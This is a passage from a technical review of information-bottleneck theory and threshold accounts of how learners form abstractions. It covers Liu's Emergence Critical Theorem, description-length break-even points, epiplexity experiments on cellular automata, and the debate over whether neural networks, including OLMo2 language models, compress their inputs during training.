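In all these examples, new distinctions appear as the information budget grows and merge as it shrinks. Wu and Fischer shrank the budget in their digit experiment by first training each network at β = 100, where the penalty on information about the input was light, and then lowering β to its final value. If a network failed to recognise a class at a low β, it had lost that class, or never kept it, as the penalty grew heavier.

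A greater shortage of capacity leaves the best code with fewer categories, which is hard to reconcile with any version of the capacity threshold claim in which an excess of data creates additional features. It fits better with a weaker version, in which shortage makes a learner rely on broader categories. A learner that can keep only 1 bit about the clouds has to use "usually brings rain" as a category, while a learner with 2 bits can treat the four kinds of cloud separately. The broad category is more general and predicts nearly as well as the finer ones.

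The theory is about layer capacity, not storage capacity. Its control quantity is β, or equivalently the number of bits allowed per input, and the number of training examples doesn't appear in its equations. The equations do contain the joint distribution of inputs and targets, which Tishby and colleagues assume is known rather than estimated from a sample. A learner that has seen a million clouds therefore faces the same critical points as one that has seen a thousand, if both know the true chances of rain. More clouds could move the critical points only if they included new kinds, which would change the distribution.

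The locations of the critical points also conflict with the step THRESHOLD as it stands. Identifying a cloud takes 2 bits, so the data exceed any budget below 2 bits. But the first split happens as the budget rises from zero, and the second when it reaches about 1 bit. By the time the budget matches the data at 2 bits, the code is only finishing a separation that began much earlier. The mismatch is larger for the weather station. Exact values of temperature and wind would take infinitely many bits, so the data exceed every finite budget, yet the wind enters the code at 1.84 bits. The critical points depend on the correlations between input and target, not on the total information in the input.

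These results describe the best possible codes, which a learner may not find. Tishby and colleagues proved that their algorithm converges, but it can converge on different answers from different starting guesses. *Nonlinear Information Bottleneck* notes that training a network on the objective is also not guaranteed to reach the overall optimum. Exact methods work mainly for Gaussian variables and for problems with few possible values.

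Rose's experiments show how large the gap can be even in simple clustering. On data from six groups of different sizes and spreads, Rose ran a standard algorithm 25 times, each time starting from random representatives. It got stuck at an average squared error of 12.5 in 80% of the runs, and reached its best result, 6.4, only once. Slow cooling reached 5.7. Gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment of weights that trains most networks, differs from both procedures, and ordinary training doesn't explicitly penalize information. Researchers have to measure whether such training compresses a network's representations anyway.

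### Targets that the input determines completely

The sequence of critical points depends on some uncertainty about the target. Many classification tasks have none, because each input has exactly one correct label. *Caveats for information bottleneck in deterministic scenarios* (Kolchinsky, Tracey and Van Kuyk, 2018) showed that the method behaves very differently for such tasks. The same applies to a training set in which each input occurs only once, because each input then has a single label even if the real relationship is noisy.

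When the target is the object in each of the sixteen images, up to 2 bits of what the best code carries about the image can also be about the object. Further bits add nothing about the object. The graph of the most information about the target against information about the input therefore rises with a slope of 1, then goes flat at 2 bits. For clouds, the graph curves, and each value of β selects a different point on it. For the images, every point on the rising section has the same slope, so varying β can't select a particular one.

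For any β below 1, the best code carries no information about the image, and for any finite β above 1, it specifies the object in full. All the categories appear together at β = 1, where every point on the sloping line is equally good. Wu and Fischer's condition is consistent with this, since a target that the input determines completely has a correlation of 1 with it. The wrong labels in their experiments made the tests realistic and also added the noise that spreads the critical points out. Kolchinsky and colleagues also proved that if the relationship is only slightly noisy, the same problems remain in approximate form.

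A fixed limit on information doesn't solve the problem either. A learner limited to 1 bit could group cups with shoes and books with keys, or cups with keys and shoes with books. It could also name the object half the time, at random, and send a blank signal otherwise. All three codes carry 1 bit about the image and 1 bit about the object, so they score equally well under the information bottleneck, even though the last contains no broader category. Kolchinsky and colleagues make the same point with photographs of dogs and teapots. If the labels are just distinct names, nothing in the objective favours merging border collies with golden retrievers before merging either with teapots.

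The researchers tested the argument by training networks with a two-unit bottleneck layer on all ten MNIST digits. As expected, varying the weight on compression in the standard objective produced only three kinds of code: one uncompressed, one with a compact cluster for each digit, and one collapsed into a single cluster. The collapse came earlier than the theory predicts, at a β of about 2.2 instead of 1. They attributed this to practical details of training.

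They then changed the objective to penalize the square of the information about the input. Each extra bit then adds a larger penalty than the last, so different weights can select different points on the straight line. As they increased the weight on the penalty, the networks went from ten clusters to six, three and finally one. The groupings were arbitrary, although the mergers looked like the formation of broader categories. In one network with three clusters, the digits 1 and 7 each had a cluster and the other eight digits shared the third. Other runs with the same settings grouped the digits differently. Since the digits are about equally common, any division into groups of eight, one and one carries about the same information. For the ABSTRACTION step, this is a clear case of compression close to the theoretical optimum producing groups with no evident use beyond the task.

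The same experiment bears on whether limited capacity causes abstraction. With no penalty on information, the two-unit layer kept about 11.5 bits about each image, far more than the 3.3 bits needed to identify the digit. With even a very small penalty, the networks dropped the surplus and gathered each digit into its own compact cluster, while still predicting the labels almost perfectly. The penalty was enough to remove this detail even though the layer had ample room for it.

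## Proposals that exceeding capacity forces new features to appear

According to the information bottleneck, a learner with less capacity should use fewer, broader categories. Several other theories predict that a learner gains a feature once some quantity passes a limit. These theories differ in the quantity and the limit, and in most of them the limit isn't the learner's capacity.

### The Emergence Critical Theorem

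Liu and colleagues give the most explicit version of the THRESHOLD step in a result they call the Emergence Critical Theorem. By "emergence" they mean the spontaneous appearance of large-scale order, such as the alignment of atoms in a magnet or the features that neural networks learn. In their account, new features make up for information that an observer can't encode. The observer can be part of the system, such as one layer of a network.

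Liu and colleagues describe a system S as a set of variables X₁, …, X_d and build a matrix of the mutual information between every pair:

Iᵢⱼ = I(Xᵢ;Xⱼ)

The entries on the diagonal are the entropies of the individual variables. A standard decomposition splits the matrix into independent patterns, or modes, with strengths σ₁, σ₂ and so on, from strongest to weakest. If pᵢ is each mode's share of the total strength, the effective rank of the matrix is

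R(S) = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

This is roughly the number of modes that matter. It equals 10 for ten equally strong modes and is close to 1 if a single mode dominates. Liu and colleagues use it as their measure of the system's "information structural complexity".

They define the observer's encoding capacity C as the most information that any summary with at most k dimensions can carry about S. Because C is in bits and R(S) is a number of modes, they convert one into the other by treating the strength of each mode as its price:

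C′ = the largest n for which σ₁ + … + σₙ ≤ C

The theorem states that if R(S) > C′, there must be a new global feature f with

I(f;S) / H(S) > θ

They suggest a cut-off θ of 0.05, so the feature must carry more than 5% of the information in the system. The proof has four parts:

1. Modes beyond the first C′ don't fit into the encoding. Each may be weak, but together they can hold a lot of information.
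2. The observer should encode as much about S as its budget allows. Weighted sums of the variables miss complicated dependencies, so the system has to introduce a nonlinear feature.
3. With a target Y added, the information bottleneck equations give the best encoding. If capacity is too small, predictions from the encoding differ from predictions based on the full system. Liu and colleagues call this difference the driving force that compels the system to generate a new feature.
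4. If the dependencies are nonlinear, one can construct the feature with kernel methods, which take weighted sums of transformed variables.

This argument shows that an observer with too little capacity loses information, but not that the system responds by generating something.

A small example shows the gap. Let S be ten independent coin flips, and let the observer record five bits. No flip provides information about any other, so the matrix has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. It has ten modes of strength 1, which gives R(S) = 10 and C′ = 5, and the theorem's condition holds. The new feature in the theorem could be the sixth flip, which carries 1 of the system's 10 bits and so is above the 5% cut-off. But this flip was already part of the system, and it isn't global, because it depends on only one variable. The observer also can't record it without dropping a flip it already records.

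If the observer can record all ten flips, the system doesn't exceed the observer's capacity, but the sixth flip still carries 10% of the information. The theorem's conclusion therefore doesn't depend on exceeding capacity. If any function of the system counts as a feature, the complete list of flips also passes the cut-off, with 100% of the information. If only yes-or-no features count, the theorem is false for larger systems, because a yes-or-no feature of twenty or more flips carries at most 5% of the information, however little the observer can record.

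The conversion from bits to modes can also go wrong. Suppose ten sensors all report the same coin flip. Every entry in the matrix is 1, so it has one mode, with strength 10. No summary can carry more than 1 bit about this system, which is less than the mode requires, so C′ is 0. R(S) is 1, so the condition for emergence holds even though any one sensor provides all the information about the system.

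Another problem with the appeal to nonlinear features is that Liu and colleagues define C as a maximum over all summaries of the permitted size, including nonlinear ones. A nonlinear feature could therefore improve on a poor linear encoding, but it couldn't take the observer beyond C.

The appendix describes the construction of the new feature as heuristic and leaves a rigorous proof to future work. The construction uses the first mode that doesn't fit to form a weighted sum of the variables. It calculates the cut-off θ from the strength of that same mode, minus a small tolerance, so the feature passes by definition. At most, the theorem shows that some informative function of the system exists, which is much weaker than showing that a learner will form it.

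Liu and colleagues propose tests on simulated magnets, gene expression and neural networks, but did not run them. Their clearest prediction is that narrower layers are more likely to produce new features, at the risk of losing information. Training the same network at several widths on the same data would test this. They suggest comparing a full network with one restricted to linear mappings, but this would measure the benefit of nonlinearity rather than the effect of capacity.

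### When a rule pays for itself

Another kind of threshold comes from the cost of stating a rule. Under the minimum description length principle, the best model of some data is the one that gives the shortest total description. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, give the usual two-part form:

L(x) = min over models M of [ L(M) − log₂ P(x|M) ]

L(M) is the number of bits needed to describe the model, and −log₂ P(x|M) is the number needed to describe the data x given the model. A complicated model is worth having only if it shortens the description of the data by more than its own length.

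Suppose a learner records the plurals of English nouns. Without a rule, each plural takes 6 bits. With a 200-bit rule for adding "-s", each takes only 2 bits, to mark whether the noun is an exception and of what kind. The rule saves 4 bits per noun, so it breaks even at 200/4 = 50 nouns:

| Nouns | Bits without the rule | Bits with the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 120 | 240 |
| 50 | 300 | 300 |
| 100 | 600 | 400 |
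| 200 | 1,200 | 600 |

The shortest description changes abruptly after the fiftieth noun, although its length doesn't jump. More data leads to a new abstraction in this example, but the calculation doesn't include a storage limit. A learner that always uses the shortest description adopts the rule at the same point whether it can store a thousand bits or a billion.

A learner that lists plurals until it runs out of room would behave differently. With 600 bits of storage, it fills up at 100 nouns and could then switch to the rule and hold 200 in total. With 1,200 bits, it wouldn't need the rule until it had seen 200 nouns. The capacity threshold claim describes this behaviour, and an experimenter could recognise it because the switch moves when storage changes. A severe shortage of storage prevents this abstraction, because below 300 bits the list holds more nouns than the rule would allow,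 and below 200 bits the rule doesn't fit at all.

*Counterfactual Basis Extension and Representational Geometry* (2025) applies the same reasoning to the growth of concepts, treating a new concept as an extra dimension in the space a learner uses to describe its experience. The learner adds the dimension only if it explains enough of the remaining error to outweigh a fixed penalty for complexity. Evidence can therefore build up for a long time with no visible effect before a concept appears all at once, and a larger penalty delays the change. If the existing concepts already fit the data, more data of the same kind adds no new ones. For example, a learner that has the plural rule would form no new concept from another million regular nouns, even if they far exceeded its storage.

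The choice is more complicated when several features can serve the same purpose. Suppose a network learns to recognise cows in photographs, most of which show cows on grass. A grass detector uses 20 bits and saves 3 bits per photograph, while a detector for the shape of a cow uses 200 bits and saves 4. By itself, the shape detector would make up for its 200 bits after 50 photographs. But compared with the grass detector, it uses 180 more bits and saves only 1 more per photograph, so switching to it saves bits overall only after 180 photographs.

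In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar (2026) predict that as training data accumulate, networks move from simple shortcuts to more complex features only when those features shorten the description of the data by more than they lengthen the description of the model. On a partly synthetic benchmark, neural networks came to rely on features in the same order as the best two-part compressors. This is evidence that a description-length threshold can describe ordinary networks, not only ideal learners.

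The features a network learns after such a transition aren't always more general. Kasetty and colleagues identify cases where the complex feature is an unreliable cue from the environment, so having less data protects the network from learning it. In the cow example, shape is a better guide than grass in new places. But if the more complex feature were a detailed description of one farm, crossing the threshold would make the network worse elsewhere, so a saving in bits doesn't guarantee abstraction.

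*Compression-Driven Abstraction Under Limited Inference* models a learner that chooses the kind of representation that minimises two-part description length plus a penalty for the computation needed to use it. The learner has a fixed search budget and considers only a shortlist of candidates. The model gives threshold conditions for adopting rules, chunks (sequences treated as single units) and symmetries, and it predicts step-like changes as experience accumulates.

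A symmetry lets one stored pattern represent several. If a tile pattern takes 30 bits and appears in four rotations, storing one version and a general rule for rotation saves 90 bits per pattern, before counting the rule itself. A 200-bit rule therefore reduces total storage once there are three such patterns. If each pattern has eight versions related by rotation and reflection, and a rule covering both also takes 200 bits, the rule reduces total storage with just one pattern, because it replaces 210 bits.

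The paper's simulations reproduced a trade-off between computation and coverage, and a symmetry threshold that varied with the number of transformations. In its language-model experiments, semantic and exact symmetry learning did not always occur together. There were also bottlenecks in the set of candidates, as one would expect if the models considered only a shortlist of options. These results are more relevant to the shortlist than to the threshold, since a learner could consider only a few options and still acquire a rule gradually.

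### Working memory and search

A limit on how much a learner can consider at once is different from a limit on how much it can store. *Mathematics for and by human cognition* (2026) argues that limited working memory pushes people to organise concepts into hierarchies. If someone can consider only C concepts at a time, a search through N of them takes about C log_C N steps with a hierarchy, compared with N without one.

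Suppose a mathematician needs one fact out of 1,000 and can consider ten things at a time. Choosing among ten branches of mathematics, then ten topics, then ten facts means considering 30 items instead of 1,000. One level is enough for up to ten facts, two levels for up to 100, and three for up to 1,000. This argument comes close to the capacity threshold claim, because more levels are needed once the number of concepts exceeds the capacity of working memory.

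The limit still doesn't force the mathematician to form abstractions. They could work through the 1,000 facts slowly, in a hundred arbitrary batches of ten. The hierarchy would also save time for someone with a much larger working memory, if each item took time to consider. It saves time only if the name of each group reveals what is in it. Numbered folders of randomly sorted facts would fit working memory equally well but wouldn't help with the search.

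### Epiplexity and limited computing time

A learner may have room for a pattern but not enough computing time to find or use it. Finzi and colleagues introduced a measure called epiplexity, short for "epistemic complexity", to describe what such a learner can extract from data. Among all programs that can assign probabilities to the data within a time limit T, they select the program P* that minimises

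|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

Here |P| is the program's length in bits, X is the whole dataset, and E denotes an average over the datasets that could have occurred. They then divide the total into two parts:

S_T(X) = |P*|

H_T(X) = E[log₂ 1/P*(X)]

The first part, S_T, is the epiplexity, which measures the structure available to a learner with that much computing time. The second, H_T, is the time-bounded entropy, which measures what the learner still can't predict.

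Random coin flips have high time-bounded entropy but almost no epiplexity, because a very short program can assign every sequence the same probability. A sequence that alternates between 0 and 1 has little of either. The output of a good pseudorandom number generator comes from a short program, but it counts as random for any learner that lacks the time to work out the starting value. The definition limits the programs' computing time, but Finzi and colleagues note that it could limit their memory instead.

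Researchers estimate epiplexity by training neural networks, since nobody can search through all possible programs. The simpler method plots a network's prediction error as it falls during training and measures the area between that curve and the final error. A network that keeps improving for a long time has absorbed a lot of structure. The more rigorous method trains a student network on examples generated by a teacher and adds up the information the student needs. The simpler estimate is usually several times larger, but the two correlate well, particularly among similar datasets. *Compositional Objectives* (2026) points out that neither method naturally provides a signal that is easy to compute and could train a network to seek out such structure directly.

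Finzi and colleagues first tested the measure on cellular automata. These are rows of cells, each either 0 or 1, in which a fixed rule updates every cell from its own state and those of its two neighbours. Language models saw a starting row of 64 cells and had to predict the row 48 steps later. The researchers compared three rules, each with a dataset of 100 million tokens:

| Rule | Behaviour | Epiplexity | Time-bounded entropy |
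|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Repeating patterns | Low | Low |
| 30 | Output that looks random | Almost none | Highest |
| 54 | Patterns that move and collide | High | Medium |

The results for rule 30 are evidence against the idea that too much information is enough to produce abstractions. Its output contained the most information that the models couldn't predict, and they made no progress on it. They learned substantial structure from rule 54 because its output was partly predictable.

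Real data showed a similar difference. Finzi and colleagues compared web text, records of chess games and small photographs under a fixed computing budget. The photographs contained the most total information but the least epiplexity, because more than 99% of their information was unpredictable detail such as exact pixel values. Text had the most epiplexity. The total amount of information in the data therefore did not determine how much structure a learner extracts.

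### A threshold where the learned structure shrinks

Another experiment with rule 54 comes closest to showing that a shortage of computation can make a learner form richer concepts. A model can predict the row many steps ahead by applying the short rule repeatedly, which is exact but takes a lot of computation. Or it can learn the patterns that the rule produces, such as gliders that move across the row, and what happens when they collide. The second method takes less computation but needs a longer program, because there are many patterns to describe.

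Finzi and colleagues trained one type of model to predict the final row directly and another to generate the intermediate rows first. At low computing budgets, direct prediction worked better, and its epiplexity rose as the budget grew. Beyond a certain budget, the step-by-step model suddenly worked better, and both the total description length and the epiplexity dropped sharply. The researchers think the step-by-step model had probably learned to apply the simple rule repeatedly.

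A shortage of computing time thus made it useful for the models to learn about gliders, which a learner with more time could ignore. This supports a version of the step CAUSE, with computing time in place of storage. However, the threshold worked in the opposite direction from the one expected, because models with enough time to cross it replaced a long description of many patterns with one short rule. Below the threshold, models with more computing time learned more about the patterns than models with less, so the greatest shortage did not produce the most structure.

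The experiment depends on a short rule that a model can find and run. Finzi and colleagues consider such rules uncommon and expect that, at realistic compute budgets, more computation will reveal more structure in natural data. Simulating the physics behind a photograph might in principle give a shorter description of it than learning about cups and shoes, but no practical learner could do it.

Hidden information can also lead a model to learn a method that the process generating its data didn't use. In another experiment, a program generated sequences of eight symbols from a table of probabilities, and a model had to predict them after seeing only part of the table. It learned to use the visible probabilities and to estimate the missing ones from the sequence so far. Epiplexity was higher when part of the table was hidden than when all or none of it was, because the model needed both methods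 only when the table was partly hidden. The model learned to estimate the missing probabilities because this improved its predictions, and the researchers didn't have to fill its storage to make this happen.

Finzi and colleagues tested whether such structure is reusable by training models on chess games written with either the moves or the final position first. Starting with the final position made the task harder, since the model had to work out how the game could have reached it. This order produced higher epiplexity, except at small computing budgets, where the difference disappeared. After further training on new tasks, both groups solved chess puzzles about equally well, but models trained with the position first were much better at judging which player was ahead. Finzi and colleagues stress that high epiplexity doesn't guarantee good performance on any particular new task.

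### What each theory compares

The theories can look alike because they all predict a change when one quantity exceeds another. The quantities are quite different:

| Theory | Quantity that must be larger | Quantity it must exceed | Resulting change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Modes in the system | Modes the observer can encode | A new global feature |
| Two-part description length | Bits a rule saves over all cases | Bits needed to state the rule | A new rule |
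| *Counterfactual Basis Extension and Representational Geometry* | Error that a new concept would explain | Penalty for complexity | A new concept |
| *Compression-Driven Abstraction Under Limited Inference* | Bits that a representation saves | Bits needed to state it, plus the cost of using it | A rule, chunk or symmetry |
| *Mathematics for and by human cognition* | Concepts to search | Concepts that fit in working memory | Another level of grouping |
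| Finzi and colleagues, for rule 54 | Computing time available | Time needed to apply the rule repeatedly | One short rule replaces many patterns |

The two experiments that test the step CAUSE would also help distinguish these theories. Adding more examples of the same kind brings a learner closer to the point where a rule saves more bits than it takes to store. It doesn't affect the theorem of Liu and colleagues, because their matrix depends on how the variables are related, not on how many examples the learner has seen. Their inequality therefore concerns layer capacity, and having more training data than the learner can store can't satisfy it.

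Giving the learner more storage, with the same data and computing time, doesn't change the break-even point for a rule that already fitted in the original storage. It should not change the rule 54 threshold either, because extra storage doesn't provide the time to run the rule. More storage would delay the abstraction only in a learner that forms it once its storage is full.

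## Whether networks compress their inputs as they train

Ordinary training doesn't penalize networks for retaining information, so only experiments can show whether it produces codes like those of the information bottleneck. The step SELECTION depends on the answer. In 2017, two researchers reported that networks discard irrelevant information during training even though they aren't explicitly trained to do so. Later experiments found that much of that result came from how the information was measured, and the dispute now extends to large language models.

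### The information plane

*Deep Learning and the Information Bottleneck Principle* (Tishby and Zaslavsky, 2015) proposed describing each layer of a network by how much information its activity Z carries about the input X and about the correct label Y. These two quantities, I(X;Z) and I(Z;Y), are the horizontal and vertical axes of a graph called the information plane. The data processing inequality implies that no layer can lie to the right of the layer before it or above it. If a network discards only irrelevant detail, each layer lies to the left of the one before it, at the same height.

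Tishby and Zaslavsky also argued that a network has to compress in order to generalise. In a finite sample, some features of the input seem to predict the label only by chance. With n training examples, c classes and a representation with K possible values, the apparent information about the label can differ from the true amount by something proportional to

cK/√n, where K ≈ 2^I(X;Z)

Each extra bit about the input doubles this possible error, and it takes four times as many examples to bring the error back down.

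The formula describes the worst case, so a network that keeps more bits may still generalise well. The pressure to compress here comes from a shortage of data, rather than from limited capacity as in the capacity threshold claim, so a detailed representation becomes less risky as the amount of data grows.

### Fitting and compression

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, tracked small networks across the information plane during training. Each input was a pattern of twelve binary digits representing points on a sphere. All 4,096 patterns were equally likely, so identifying one takes 12 bits. The labels followed a rule that gives the same answer when the sphere is rotated. Grouping the patterns that are rotations of one another yields 64 groups, so a layer could record only the group, using at most 6 bits, and lose no information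 about the label.

The layers narrowed from 12 units to 2. Each unit added up its weighted inputs and applied the tanh function, which maps any number into the range from −1 to 1. To estimate information, the researchers divided this range into 30 equal bins and replaced each unit's activity with the number of its bin. Two input patterns count as identical at a layer if they put each of its units in the same bin.

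They trained 50 networks from different random starting weights, each on a random 85% of the patterns. During the fitting phase, which lasted a few hundred epochs (passes through the training data), the layers gained information about the label. During the compression phase, which lasted thousands more, the layers lost information about the input while their information about the label mostly increased. By the end, the layers were very close to the theoretical optimum.

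Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby attributed the compression to randomness in training. The networks learned by stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the weights after each small batch of examples. At first, the adjustments from different batches point in similar directions. Once the errors are small, the adjustments vary almost at random, and the weights wander among settings that fit the training data about equally well. They argued that this wandering erases details of the input that don't affect the label and largely explains why deep networks don't overfit.

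Two other findings from these experiments fit poorly with the capacity threshold claim. When the networks trained on only 5% of the patterns, the compression phase also removed information about the true rule, so the compressed representations worked less well on new cases. This kind of failure would count against the step ABSTRACTION. With more training data, the networks' middle layers ended up with more information about the input, because more of its details became relevant to the label.

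### Tanh and ReLU

In *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2018) reproduced the result with the original code, then replaced tanh with the rectified linear function (ReLU), which was already common in practice. ReLU turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged. The ReLU layers gained information about the input throughout training, with no compression phase.

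A single unit is enough to explain why tanh and ReLU give different results. Suppose its input X follows a normal distribution with a variance of 1, and its activity is tanh(wX), where the weight w grows during training. When w = 1, the values spread almost evenly over the 30 bins, and the estimated information is about 4.9 bits. When w = 10, most values are so close to −1 or 1 that they fall in the two outermost bins, and the estimate drops to about 2 bits. As w grows further, the estimate approaches 1 bit. With ReLU, all negative inputs give zero, but the positive ones spread over a wider range as w grows, so the estimate keeps rising.

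Saxe and colleagues also tested whether random differences between batches cause the compression. They trained networks on the whole training set at every step, which removes those differences, and found about the same amount of compression. The shift from consistent to random adjustments also appeared in networks that didn't compress.

Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby rejected the criticism while the paper was still under review, writing in a public forum that the critics "don't know how to estimate mutual information correctly", according to *Information Bottleneck* (2021). Later studies didn't fully support either side. *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) found that ReLU networks sometimes compressed, and that compression could come before fitting. Three other activation functions with no upper limit also produced compression. But *Information Bottleneck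 Theory on Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) found no compression phase in standard image-recognition networks, even with tanh.

*Information Bottleneck* reports that, of the studies Geiger reviewed, six found a compression phase, six did not, and nine had mixed results. According to *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi, 2026), Geiger's review also showed that the choice of estimator strongly affects the outcome.

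### What the bins measure

Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018) identified a more basic problem in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*. The tanh function never gives the same output for two different inputs, so with almost any weights, a layer responds differently to each of the 4,096 patterns. Its true information about the pattern is therefore exactly 12 bits throughout training. If the inputs can take any value in a continuous range, the true information is infinite. Either way, it cannot fall. When the researchers made the bins small enough, the estimates rose to 12 bits and stayed there.

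The estimates in the earlier studies fell because the activity formed clusters. Goldfeld and colleagues illustrate this with a single tanh unit whose activity includes a little random noise. Its inputs are −3, −1 and 1, which belong to one class, and 3, which belongs to the other. If the four inputs are equally common and the noise is small enough that they can all be told apart, the unit carries 2 bits of information about its input. As its weight grows, the responses to −3 and −1 merge near the lower limit of tanh, leaving 1.5 bits. Then the response to 1 joins them, leaving 0.81 bits, so the unit still separates the classes but no longer distinguishes between members of the first.

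In a network that contains noise, this clustering is a real loss of information. Goldfeld and colleagues added noise to every hidden unit of the 2017 network, and the information its tanh layers held about the input rose and then fell during training. The clusters consisted mostly of inputs from the same class, so the network mainly lost distinctions that didn't affect the label, as SELECTION predicts. In a separate test on handwritten digits, networks made about 50 errors on 10,000 images with or without small amounts of noise.

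How much a network compresses still depends on how much noise the experimenter adds. With more noise, members of a class are indistinguishable from the start, so tightening the clusters removes little further information. The noise also gives each layer a limited capacity that the original network didn't have.

Clusters can form even when a layer keeps nearly all the information about its input. In a digit network without added noise, almost every one of the 10,000 images still had its own code in every layer throughout training, even with only two bins per unit. But in the last two layers, images of the same digit were clearly closer together than images of different digits. As with the digit network of Bernardi and colleagues, a later layer can then ignore the differences within a cluster.

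### Generalization without compression

The original theory also requires that compression improve performance on new cases. Goldfeld and colleagues tested this by constraining the weights of the noisy tanh network so that its units rarely reached their limits. Compression almost disappeared, and accuracy on new patterns was 98%, compared with 97% without the constraint. The difference is small, but it is the opposite of what the theory predicts. In the unconstrained network, the test loss (a measure of error on new patterns) began to rise after about 3,200 epochs while two of the layers kept compressing. With the constraint, the test loss didn't rise.

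Saxe and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with linear networks, which apply no tanh or ReLU function and are simple enough for exact calculations. These networks generalised without compressing. *What Information Does a ResNet Compress?* (2020) discusses an image classifier that Jacobsen and colleagues built so that its input can be reconstructed exactly from its internal activity. The paper suggests that such a network gradually separates relevant from irrelevant components, so that the final classification step can drop the irrelevant ones.

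Compression is still mathematically connected to generalization. Westphal, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning*, cite work by Kawaguchi and colleagues (2023) that relates I(X;Z) to a bound on the error on new cases. Under such an upper bound, low information is one way to keep the error down, but a network with high information won't necessarily generalize badly, so the bound is compatible with all of these counterexamples.

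Total information may also be the wrong thing to measure. Saxe and colleagues trained networks on inputs in which only some components affected the answer. During training, the networks lost information about the irrelevant components, even though their total information about the input rose. They lost it while fitting the data, not in a separate phase afterwards. According to Spiridonov and colleagues, Gabrié and colleagues (2019) found that ReLU networks can compress when the task contains both relevant and irrelevant information.

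These results support SELECTION better than the original compression phase did. A network can discard information that is irrelevant to its objective while learning more about everything else, and a single total of the information it holds would not show this. The results support CAUSE less, because neither finding shows that the networks were short of capacity.

### Synergy and recoverability

Westphal and colleagues replaced the horizontal axis of the information plane with a different quantity. It depends on synergy, the information that several input features provide together but not separately. For N features, their measure of complexity is

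(1/2N) Σ [I(Xᵢ;Q) + I(X₋ᵢ;Q)]

Here Xᵢ is one feature, X₋ᵢ is all the others, and Q is a variable built from the network's outputs and the correct labels. Q gives extra weight to combinations of output and label that occur more often than chance. When the network makes no errors, Q is the same as the label.

Suppose the input is two coin flips. One network reports the first flip, and another reports whether the two flips differ. Both outputs carry 1 bit of information about the input, so the usual measure doesn't distinguish them. The new measure is 0.5 for the first network and 0 for the second, because neither flip alone provides any evidence about whether they differ.

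With this measure, Westphal and colleagues found compression for tanh, ReLU and three other activation functions, whereas the standard measure showed it only for tanh. They also found it in image classifiers with 20 to 110 layers. However, a fall in this measure means that the output depends more on combinations of features. It doesn't show that any hidden layer has lost information, since the formula involves only inputs, outputs and labels. Most of the experiments also estimate information with bins, so some of the earlier uncertainty remains.

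Spiridonov and colleagues studied convolutional networks, whose layers apply the same small filters to every patch of an image. For each layer, they trained a linear decoder to reconstruct patches of the layer's input from its output, which avoids estimating mutual information. The layer's "recoverability" is the share of the variance in its input that the decoder can reconstruct. They repeated the test with random weights in place of the trained ones, which separates the effect of learning from that of the network's design.

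In ten of 13 networks, average recoverability was lower with trained weights than with random ones. The differences were small, from a drop of 0.103 to a rise of 0.039, and four of the ten drops were 0.01 or less, about the size of the method's uncertainty. Training therefore had little overall effect on how much of its input each layer passed on, though it may still have changed which parts survived. Giving a random layer the directions of the trained weights usually raised recoverability, while making its units active as rarely as the trained ones lowered it, so opposite effects of training could partly cancel out.

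The best predictor of recoverability was how varied the input was compared with the number of output channels the layer had to describe it. Four layers in one network, ResNet50, had identical dimensions, but their inputs varied along different numbers of independent directions:

| Input directions per output channel | Recoverability |
|---|---|
| 3.5 | 0.85 |
| 6.8 | 0.52 |
| 6.9 | 0.52 |
| 7.6 | 0.38 |

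This supports the version of EXCESS that concerns layer capacity, since a layer loses more information when its input has more variety than it can pass on. But layers with random weights also lose information, so this loss alone doesn't show that a network has learned what to discard.

The training task does seem to affect how varied a layer's input is. In the last layer of another network, VGG16, recoverability was 0.98 after training on ten image classes and 0.75 after training on a hundred. The gap was about the same when the researchers gave the tested layers random weights, so it came from the input to those layers. A likely explanation is that the earlier layers had removed more variety when the network had fewer classes to distinguish.

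### Compression in large language models

Conklin and colleagues brought the information plane to language models, which are too large for the original method of binning every unit. They used a "soft-entropy" estimator, which works as follows:

1. Run text through the model and scale each layer's activity to a length of 1, so that only its direction matters.
2. Choose 100 reference directions at random.
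3. Assign each activity partly to every reference direction, with more weight on those it lies closest to.
4. Average these assignments over all the text and calculate the entropy of the result, on a scale where 1 means an even spread over the 100 directions.
5. Repeat the calculation separately for each token (a word or part of a word) and subtract the average of these entropies from the total.

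The result is an estimate of I(X;Z), where the input X is the current token. Replacing the current token with the text that follows gives an estimate of I(Z;Y). The researchers repeated the calculations for sequences of two, three and four tokens. They call the ratio I(Z;Y)/I(X;Z) the model's "optimality". At a ratio of 1, all the information Z contains about the input is also information about the text that follows.

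They applied this to OLMo2, a family of models whose developers released copies from many stages of training. The version with 7 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) first gained information about the following text, then slowly lost information about the input and moved towards a ratio of 1. This second phase began as its prediction error started to level off. The 32-billion-parameter version behaved similarly. The two phases also appeared in the 7-billion version when the researchers used other text or halved the number of reference directions.

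For single tokens, the 7-billion-parameter model lost information about the input but kept its information about the next token, which fits SELECTION. For sequences of three or four tokens, it lost both kinds of information. Conklin and colleagues suggest that this is because preceding and following text are so alike that a model can't easily compress one without the other.

They also compared 47 finished models on six benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and instruction following. Models with higher optimality for single tokens tended to score better (rank correlation 0.52). Information about the next token by itself barely correlated with the scores (0.08), and information about the current token correlated negatively (−0.38). Optimality didn't predict scores on the instruction-following benchmark. The comparison is observational, so better data or training methods could have improved both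 optimality and scores.

### Limits of the language-model estimates

The estimates cover at most four tokens of context, although the models received up to 512. Most four-token sequences are so rare that their results are noisy. The method also ignores the length of each activity vector. Conklin and colleagues present their figures as a way to compare models on the same text, not as the true amount of information in each model.

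Goldfeld and colleagues' objection also applies here. A language model can encode a token in very small differences in activity, which the soft assignments blur together. A fall in the estimate shows that the activity for different tokens has become more similar in direction, but the differences that remain may still distinguish them.

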